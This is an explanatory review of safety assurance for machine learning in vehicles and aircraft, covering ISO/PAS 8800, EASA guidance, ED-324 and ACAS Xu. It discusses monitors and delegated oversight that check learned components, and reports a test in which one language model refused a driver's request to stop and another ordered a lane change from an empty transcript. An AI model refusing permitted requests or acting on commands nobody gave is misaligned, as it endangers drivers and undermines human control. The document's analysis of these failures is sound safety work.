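ISO lists three causes of unsafe behaviour that the document addresses. The examples here are invented.

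| Cause | Example in a pedestrian detector | Standard that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network misses a woman in a dark coat, although everything works as built | ISO 21448 |
| Systematic error | A programming mistake shifts every box to the left | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware error | A memory fault changes one of the network's weights | ISO 26262 |

ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model that traces the causes of output insufficiencies back to training. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a version in which a functional insufficiency results from limits in the training data or the network's design. The resulting error becomes dangerous only if later processing fails to catch it. Burton's examples of underlying causes include distributional shift and a lack of scalable oversight, both standard topics in alignment research.

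ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Carmakers do that for the whole vehicle under the older standards, so work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already assigned to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes too much. Someone must first turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and the paper argues that existing standards do not achieve this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. AMLAS also depends on safety requirements set elsewhere.

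### From safety requirements to monitoring on the road

The main clauses follow the life of an AI system:

- Clauses 6 and 7 place the AI system within the vehicle and set up the management of its safety.
- Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, including what kinds of evidence to use and how to evaluate the result.
- Clause 9 covers the safety requirements on the AI system.
- Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology and design.
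- Clause 11 covers data.
- Clauses 12 and 13 cover testing and safety analysis.
- Clause 14 covers operation on the road.
- Clause 15 covers confidence in the tools that developers use to build models.

The data clause has engineers develop a data set in the same steps as software. They analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the data set, design and build it, verify and validate it, and then maintain it. This partly answers the early complaint that training images had replaced the specification but had no specification of their own.

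Once cars are on the road, engineers collect field data, evaluate any new risk and decide on countermeasures. If they retrain the model, they have to validate and approve it again before sending it to the cars. They re-examine the assurance argument throughout, much as developers following UL 4600 do using performance indicators.

ISO accepts that it cannot prescribe in detail what makes an AI system safe enough, because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so it offers principles for building an argument for each project. Two carmakers could therefore both follow the document and accept very different error rates. An annex gives an example argument for supervised learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution by AMLAS's lead author, gives a worked example.

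### One requirement, from the car to the training images

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving the AI system's requirements from sources that include the safety requirements assigned to the system, a definition of the inputs it will receive, the results of safety analysis and any insufficiencies found in operation.

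Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through such a derivation in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, four years before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. The team, from Bosch and the University of York, began with one requirement, that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives in Britain, in daylight and variable weather.

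The next level is the requirement to find everyone on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, which AMLAS later reused. Gauerhof and colleagues count anyone within a metre of the crossing as near it, and justify the 50 metres by comfortable braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h each second stops in three seconds. They put the stopping distance at about 50 metres, but that is how far the car would go in three seconds without slowing down. Braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, so the requirement is stricter than braking alone needs and leaves the car about 1.5 seconds to react.

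The detector must miss a person in no more than one frame in five and place people within 50 centimetres of their true position. The camera takes 30 frames a second, so the car moves about 56 centimetres between frames. The software that receives the detections ignores a change that lasts only one frame.

The requirements on the data come last:

- Images show a road from a driver's viewpoint, through a camera like the car's own.
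- Crossings and pedestrians are of types found in Britain.
- The images cover a sufficient range of weather, light, people, distances and partly hidden pedestrians.
- Every pedestrian has a label, and each box contains the whole person but is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.
- No important type of image is under-represented.

The size of the boxes has a precise limit, but the range of people and weather only has to be "sufficient". An engineer can measure a box, but has to judge how many images of wheelchair users are enough. That judgement probably matters more for safety than the size of the boxes.

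### When the model passes for only part of its inputs

Burton treats a safety requirement as a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the output *M*(*i*) must satisfy the guarantee *G*:

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions include a British road in daylight, and the guarantee is that the detector finds the people at the crossing. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

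*P*(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, the minimum share of inputs for which the model's guarantee must hold, with inputs weighted by how often they occur on the road.

In an invented example, the detector must succeed in 99.9% of approaches to an occupied crossing, which allows 100 failures in 100,000.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Failure rate in that condition | Failures per 100,000 approaches overall |
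|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sun high | 80% | 0.02% | 16 |
| Rain | 18% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Low sun | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.125% | 125 |

The detector fails the criterion, almost entirely because of low sun. Skoglund and colleagues describe what happens next under ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers take the problem back to the design of the vehicle and may change the requirements on the AI system. They have several options:

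- They can collect more images in low sun and retrain the network.
- They can exclude low sun from the operational design domain. The rate falls to about 26 failures per 100,000 remaining approaches, but the car must now recognise low sun and stop driving itself. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how an exclusion can fail.
- They can add a radar. If it misses one in 50 of the pedestrians that the camera misses in low sun, the 100 failures become two. That rate has to come from tests on those pedestrians, because a small child may be hard for both sensors to detect.

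Burton expects many projects will have to narrow the range of situations in which the function operates, or reduce its availability, before they can make a convincing argument. This is a reasonable way to handle a weak model, as long as the engineers keep track of what they have excluded.

The average can also hide the problem. If low sun accounted for 1% of approaches instead of 2%, and dry weather for the extra 1%, the same network would pass with about 75 failures per 100,000 approaches, even though it would still fail in one of every 20 approaches in low sun. Burton notes that engineers can never know the true distribution of inputs exactly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. They should therefore set limits for each important condition as well as for the average, as Patel and Jung's tests in rain also show.

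### One network from camera to steering

All of this assumes that the car has a pedestrian detector. In an end-to-end driving system, one network turns sensor data into steering and braking, or into a path for the car to follow, and it doesn't have to produce a box around a pedestrian along the way.

Many recent systems also build on vision-language models, which developers first train on huge collections of images and text from the web. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes several ways to use them. DriveVLM combines such a model's analysis of the scene with a conventional planner, and VLM-MPC has the model set a desired speed and following distance for an ordinary controller. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, plans a path directly from camera images. None of these designs has a safety guarantee built into its structure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may brake for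 nonexistent objects or fail to detect pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude any of them, since ISO does not restrict it to particular methods or functions. The whole driving network becomes the AI model, but some of the requirements from the pedestrian example then have nothing to apply to.

| Requirement | Separate detector | One network trained by the carmaker | Network built on another company's model |
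|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops for a pedestrian | Test the car | Test the car | Test the car |
| At most one missed frame in five, and positions within 50 cm | Check the boxes | No boxes to check, unless the network also outputs them | The same |
| Training images cover British crossings and pedestrians | Check the images | Check the recorded drives | Check only the data the carmaker added |
| Every pedestrian has a correct label | Check the labels | Often no such labels, because the network learns from how people drove | The same, and the original data may be secret |
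| Something checks the output before the car acts | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Developers can train an end-to-end network to also output boxes around objects, which testers can measure, but correct boxes do not show that the network used them to steer. A carmaker that can test only the whole car also loses the ability to test a detector on thousands of crossings without driving to them. Simulation can replace some of that driving if the simulated images are realistic enough.

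Redundancy is also harder to achieve with machine learning. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a high integrity level with several subsystems of lower levels, as long as they are independent. Two parts of one network trained together on the same data are unlikely to be independent, so an independent subsystem has to come from outside the network.

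The usual proposal is a monitor, a simpler program that can block a dangerous output. Skoglund and colleagues use a network to estimate their battery's charge and a conventional program as the monitor. The monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can override the estimate before the battery overheats. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level because it is simple. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for learned components more generally, with a record that links each warning to a safety goal. According to its full title, *VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model to adapt a safety envelope, the limits within which the car may drive, to the surroundings.

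A monitor works well for a battery because a thermometer measures the danger directly, but no instrument does this for a pedestrian. To block a path that would hit someone, the monitor has to detect that person, so the requirement to detect pedestrians now applies to the monitor. A radar or lidar monitor can stop the car for any solid object ahead without recognising it, but it will struggle with a person on the pavement who is about to step out. Skoglund and colleagues add that if the monitor cannot catch every kind of failure, the AI component keeps some of the safety requirements. In end-to-end driving, the AI component will almost certainly have to keep some of them.

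Other researchers start from the car's actions. *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to end-to-end driving, and ISO/PAS 8800 also includes an STPA example. The analyst asks which control actions would be unsafe in which situations, such as failing to brake when someone is on the crossing. The analyst can ask this however the network works inside, but the cause of an unsafe action is harder to trace in an end-to-end network because it has no separate parts to examine.

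*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) also argues from behaviour. It studies SimLingo, a simulated car that drives by camera and accepts written instructions phrased like speech. The paper lists five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing. From these it builds two reusable arguments, one that the car refuses unsafe instructions and one that it carries out safe ones. Such claims can be made about a network without internal parts. But another of the five functions is to process camera information "properly", which is no easier to test than the instruction to recognise a pedestrian that troubled engineers in 2017. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of these systems, still lists reliable safety tests as an open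 problem.

### Models that another company trained

A carmaker that buys a large language model has no control over its training data or design. Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) that this breaks with the usual practice of tracing a learned component from data collection to testing. The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800 can then apply only to what the carmaker adds.

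Feakins and colleagues also examine how the document treats alignment. The document defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system", and covers it in a few short sections. An August 2024 draft gave "Alignment of intention" at most a page of an annex. The suggested measures include adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values and reward modelling. The company that trains the model usually does the reward modelling, so a carmaker can mainly choose a model, test it, write plain-text instructions for it and monitor it.

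To see how this might go wrong, Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They gave four language models 30 spoken requests each, without moving a real car.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 60 km/h in the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 31 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 52 m |
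| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 61 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 292 m |

The other delays include the time to transcribe the speech. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Besides Gemini 3 Flash Preview, they tried a second such model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but abandoned the test because it took too long to respond. Two preview models are a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, and a smaller model running inside the car might respond much faster. But a car that waited for any of these models to tell it to brake could not meet the 50-metre requirement, which leaves it 1.5 seconds.

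Two of the wrong responses were more worrying than the delays. When asked to "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech software produced an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of alignment. But the other three models stopped, and ordinary code could handle both cases by always obeying a request to stop and never acting on an empty transcript.

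Vaguer requests are harder to handle. When the driver called the vehicle in front "weird", three models moved to the right lane and GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. Either response might be sensible, depending on the traffic, and no requirement specifies what the driver wanted.

### Particular methods and AI-based tools

ISO says the document covers only the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A carmaker may therefore have to justify a test without being told which test suits a given network. Part 2 of the new standard will also apply to all methods, so detailed requirements will have to wait for later parts.

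The document also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, although Clause 15 covers the tools that developers use to build models. Feakins and colleagues report that engineers have used language models for hazard analysis, among other tasks. If a model drafts the analysis for a braking system and omits wheelchair users, and nobody notices, developers may never require the detector to find them. The carmaker could then follow every clause of ISO/PAS 8800 and still sell a car that does not stop for wheelchair users.

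## EASA's learning assurance and the joint standard ED-324

Aircraft makers, unlike carmakers, need a regulator's approval, and in Europe that regulator is EASA. EASA has been working since 2018 on how to approve learned components. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends the development assurance that regulators already accept for ordinary software. Under EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must do planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances and generalise, meaning perform well on data from outside its training set.

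The definition covers both the process and its result. An auditor can check the process for errors such as wrong labels or test images that have leaked into the training set. But a team can avoid every such error and still produce a network that misses some runways. EASA therefore also asks for evidence about the finished model, and regulators still disagree about how to balance this with evidence about the process.

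### From the Daedalean studies to a proposed rule

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first plan in February 2020, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). It also partnered with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft cameras. In March 2020 they published a 104-page report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, on whether safety-critical systems could use such networks. A second joint project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA later used Daedalean's visual landing guidance system and a Boeing system for automatic taxiing as worked examples in its guidance.

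Until binding rules exist, EASA issues this guidance as "concept papers", which describe what it expects to ask companies for. EASA (2026) described the recent steps in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific.

| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Concept Paper, Issue 01 | AI that assists a human |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 02 | AI that works in a team with a human |
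| 10 November 2025 | Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications for trustworthy AI |
| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

By 2023, EASA had noticed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules.

EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but it can apply it to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. It was already doing this in 2023. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work doesn't include any.

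The rule proposal responds to the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so the proposal covers assistance and teamwork but not the additions of 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to separate fields of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

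AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the state of EASA's rulemaking in September 2026. Public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Consultation on Proposed Issue 03 had ended on 12 August. European applicants have several hundred pages of guidance to work from, but the rules that would make it apply generally are unfinished.

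### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA sorts applications by how much a human hands over to the machine. The sublevels below follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. The examples are invented.

| AI level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor recordings in the background |
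| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Outlining the runway on a pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggesting an airport to divert to |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal, under supervision | Flying an approach that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the person | Dividing tasks with the pilot during an emergency |
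| 3A | Decides and acts, while a remote person steps in when alerted | A cargo drone with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | A cargo drone without a supervisor |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. A system that outlines the runway is only level 1A, but if pilots rely on it in fog, a misplaced outline could have serious consequences. It might therefore need a higher assurance level than a level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature.

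At first, EASA will not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience of machine learning in operation and a lack of accepted methods for assuring it. For example, DO-178C requires stricter code coverage at those levels, but code coverage means little for a neural network, and there is no agreed replacement.

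A developer cannot avoid the exclusion by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA does not lower the network's level for that reason alone, and the network has to meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

EASA also restricts early approvals to supervised learning that takes place offline, before the model enters service. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, so testers can count errors. Offline training lets engineers freeze the model before testing it, so their results still apply to the model in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that industry uses and understands this kind of learning better than the alternatives. MAA (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, likewise recommends fixed models for early uses and gives supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets as an example of a suitable training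 method.

### The W-shaped process

EASA adds a second V, for learning, to the V of conventional development, which makes a W. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers take the requirements that the aircraft's designers have assigned to the detector and define its operational design domain, such as which runways, distances, light and weather it must handle.
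2. They write requirements for the data, collect and label the images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of network and measures of performance, then train the model.
4. They test the trained model on images it has not seen. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft.
6. They test the converted model on that equipment, then in the complete system.

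Testing the trained network at the middle peak, before it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer, helps engineers tell whether to fix the data or the conversion when something goes wrong. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, and the aircraft's own computer may have to store the weights with fewer digits. A small rounding error could change where the network places the edge of a runway in some images.

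EASA numbers its objectives, with DM for data management and LM for learning management. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main ones.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | For the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define the required quality of the data and verify the data against it | Check that labels are right and that no important kind of runway or weather is missing |
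| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose suitable performance measures and test against them on independent data | Measure missed runways and errors in position on unseen airports |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it | Record the software and computers used for training |
| LM-04 | Put a number on how well the model generalises | State how far the error rate in service could differ from the rate in tests |
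| LM-06 | Document any conversion and show that it does not degrade the model | Compare the outputs before and after rounding the weights |

Applicants also have to record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw images to the final weights. An investigator who finds a strange error can then look for its origin in the data. But no one can tell from these records which requirement justifies a particular weight.

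According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions for which they declared and tested the system. This helps in deciding when to trust the detector, but it is a weaker guarantee than traceability because the network may still respond to something irrelevant inside the domain, such as a pattern of fields that surrounds many of the runways in the training images.

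Explainability is supposed to make up part of the difference. EASA distinguishes the technical explanations that developers and investigators need from the operational explanations that pilots need in flight. A heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the detector might help an engineer notice the fields, but a warning that the detector is unsure would be more useful to a pilot. EASA also requires systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation, and it expects engineers to add other safety measures if they cannot fully explain a model.

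### How many samples a generalisation bound needs

Objective LM-04 is the most mathematical of EASA's demands. The simplest way to meet it for a finished model uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Suppose that engineers freeze the runway detector and test it on *n* independent samples that represent the conditions of its use. Let *p* be its true error rate and *q* the share of the samples that it gets wrong. For any margin *ε*,

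*P*(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

The left side is the probability that the measured rate is off by *ε* or more. For 95% confidence, engineers set the right side to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2*ε*²) ≈ 1.84 / *ε*²

Estimating the error rate to within 0.01, or one percentage point, requires about 18,400 samples, and to within 0.0001 about 184 million. Each further decimal place multiplies the number by 100, because the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

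We can compare these numbers with aviation's failure targets if we assume that every flight lasts an hour, that the detector makes one decision per flight, and that every error causes a failure of the class shown. The last column uses the calculation from ISO 21448, in which about 3/*p* error-free trials show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*.

| Class of failure | Target per flight hour | Flights needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Flights needed if there is no error at all |
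|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 1.84 million | 3,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 18.4 billion | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 184 trillion | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1.84 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples here because it allows for any true error rate, including 50%, where test results vary most from one sample to the next. Results vary much less when errors are rare, and a method that takes this into account needs far fewer samples. For a major failure, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 61,000 times as many. An applicant's choice of bound can therefore decide whether LM-04 is feasible. However, the test that needs fewer samples fails if a single error occurs, and it gives only an upper limit on the error rate.

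Even on the figures in the last column, the target for catastrophic failures is out of reach and the target for hazardous ones is very difficult to meet. These failures normally require levels A and B, so the figures are consistent with EASA's exclusion, although EASA gives other reasons for it.

In practice, a separate navigation check can help the detector meet the target. Suppose the detector is allowed to err on one approach in 100, and the check misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Together they fail on one approach in 100,000, which matches the limit for a major failure. About 300 approaches without an error would support the detector's one-in-100 rate. The check's miss rate would have to be measured on approaches where the detector is wrong, as with a radar that backs up a camera.

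The samples also have to be independent, and images from the same approach are not. A camera that takes ten images a second for a minute produces 600, so 18,400 images might come from only 31 approaches. In the worst case, the detector gets either every image from an approach right or every one wrong. The engineers then have only 31 independent results, and the margin grows from one percentage point to about 24.

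Hoeffding's inequality in this form also assumes that the engineers fixed the model before they used the test data. If they test 100 versions and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. To keep the margin at 0.01 for all 100 at once, they need about 41,500 samples. Training searches through vastly more versions. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the same reasoning would require about 111 billion training images for that margin. Better theory can reduce this figure, but searching so many versions makes good results on the training set weak evidence, which is why EASA insists on independent test data.

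*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify a model over its entire input space. This is a real limitation, although a bound on the error rate is not meant to show that every output is right. It matters most for dangerous inputs that are too rare to change the error rate much.

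EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to research these difficulties. The project studied generalisation, the completeness of data and the robustness of models, and EASA planned to use the results to fill out its guidance on how applicants can comply. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that MLEAP investigated practical ways to demonstrate the bounds in LM-04, and that the usual approach combines extensive testing with theoretical analysis. In its 2026 summary, EASA calls the project's subjects central to making AI assurance practicable but does not recommend a particular bound or sample size. Applicants still have to choose a method, justify its assumptions and persuade EASA that the resulting margin is small enough for the aircraft.

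### Proposed Issue 03: rewards, overrides and credit for safety

Proposed Issue 03 extends beyond components that learn from labelled examples. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the paper completes the technical scope of the 2023 roadmap and opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Reinforcement learning adds the risk that a reward leaves out part of a safety requirement, as it did for the delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL. Neither EASA's announcement nor its September summary explains how an applicant should check that a reward matches what the designers wanted. The aviation standards groups are still working on reinforcement learning too. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the joint working group's project page, lists a separate analysis of it with a target date of June 2027.

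*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that at level 2, a person keeps full control and can override the AI at any moment. At level 3, EASA proposes two substitutes for constant supervision. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI, imitating an attentive human.

A remote supervisor depends on alerts, and may never get one if a drone's network confidently mistakes a crowded field for an empty one. Delegated oversight has the same weakness as the monitors that carmakers propose for end-to-end driving, because the watching system must recognise the danger itself. If it uses a learned component to do this, that component also needs assurance. In its September paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks for training, alerts and a workable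 way to recover.

The proposed paper also covers large language models. According to the blog post, it allows for ready-made models, under strict limits on how critical their function can be and after careful evaluation of their performance. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, because no one can currently certify it. The process depends on a declared function and a bounded domain, so an assessor would have no basis for evaluating a system with neither.

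The proposal also includes credit for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on the effects of a system's failure, not on the accidents the system might prevent. An AI that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level, subject to a minimum level and an EASA board's decision. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures.

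There is a good argument for this. If pilots sometimes land on the wrong runway, rejecting an imperfect system that would usually warn them could lead to deaths. But estimating the benefit requires knowing how often the system works and how pilots will behave once they rely on it. EASA would be asking for less evidence because of a predicted benefit that itself needs evidence. The paper also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal flying to collect data. These could supply some of that evidence, but they would not show how pilots respond to the system's advice.

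### What ED-324 covers

EASA's guidance describes what the agency wants to see, while industry is supposed to supply the detailed method. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing that method since the group published its Statement of Concerns in 2021. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324, and SAE International calls the same text ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group drew on the DEEL white paper, AMLAS and UL 4600, so methods from cars and general robotics reached aviation.

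The standard applies to equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gives the limits of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, at assurance level C or below, or the equivalent for air traffic systems. Developers still assess the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for a higher level. Cybersecurity and human factors are outside its scope.

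The group excluded levels A and B for reasons close to EASA's. The group's presentation describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the group's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on guidance for those levels.

ED-324 introduces the machine learning constituent, a unit that contains one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway detector, this would include any program that crops or brightens the image before the network receives it. Such a program is ordinary code, but changing it changes the network's input, so engineers assess the program and the network together before applying the existing standards for software and hardware.

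This lets the group leave DO-178C and its hardware counterpart unchanged. Engineers derive requirements for the constituent from the aircraft's system requirements. They manage its data, design, train and verify the model, and then hand it over for implementation. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can compare the installed model with the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system or software.

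The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These statements are compatible if "correct" means meeting the required error rate. A detector that misses one runway in 1,000 could then be correct software. But engineers normally fix a known bug in conventional code or justify leaving it in, whereas here the regulator approves a detector that is expected to miss some runways, and the rest of the aircraft has to be safe when it does.

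Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. A first ballot of SAE members ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, when the group was aiming to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that by October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, and a second issue is meant to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

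According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry about ED-324 was that it would arrive too late to support the new European rules. EASA published its first rule proposal in November 2025 without a finished standard to refer to. It will recognise the standard only if the text continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deals with models from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

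### The FAA's objection

The FAA has a more basic complaint. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it thinks ED-324 places too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that flies. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate for the deployed system:

- precision: how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
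- behaviour: what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside;
- expected error: a statistical measure of error when the model is in use;
- confidence: a quantitative assessment of how good an output is;
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- data completeness: whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

The objection is compatible with the FAA's long acceptance of DO-178C. That standard relies heavily on the development process, but its process depends on tracing code to requirements, which does not work for a neural network. A careful team and a careless one might both produce weights that nobody can read, so the surest way to tell their networks apart is to measure how they perform. A frozen network is also easy to test, because it can process millions of images without a flight.

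The process still matters when engineers measure the network's error. The estimate of expected error is only as reliable as the test images, and whether those images are independent and representative depends on how engineers collected them. Data completeness, one of the FAA's own six characteristics, concerns the data rather than the network.

The FAA also defines unintended behaviour narrowly, as the output for an input from outside the operational design domain. If the runway detector misses a runway in ordinary daylight, the miss counts towards its expected error, even if it happened because the network had learned a strange rule about the surrounding fields. An applicant could meet the required error rate without discovering the rule. EASA's demands for explainability at least give someone a reason to look for it.

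The two positions are closer than they seem. EASA's LM-04 and LM-05 require measurements of the trained model, and the presentation to the FAA describes ED-324 as "performance-based". The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a good development record should count when the measurements fall short of certainty, as they always will for rare failures. If the agencies don't agree, a company selling the same aircraft system in Europe and America may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep manufacturers from using machine learning at all.

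## Two neural networks for aircraft: ACAS Xu and the Collins cruise-level adviser

Some aircraft networks are small enough for engineers to examine much more closely than a camera-based detector. One is a prototype for ACAS Xu, which steers drones away from other aircraft. Researchers have proved that it has certain properties for every input in a stated range. Another network, made by Collins Aerospace, is less dangerous because it only recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that this second network complies with the rules.

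### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). It has seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading;
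- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The designers calculated in advance how good each advisory would be in 120 million combinations of these inputs. The resulting table of 600 million scores takes up more than 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too large for certified aircraft computers, but that a version under 120 MB would fit. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores.

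The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first. Julian and colleagues therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that pushed the scores towards the wrong ranking. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of turn advisories, up from 72–74%. The network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five inputs and produces five scores. The public versions each have six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

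Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters in which the advised direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 57% | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 1,451 | 65% | 3.1% |

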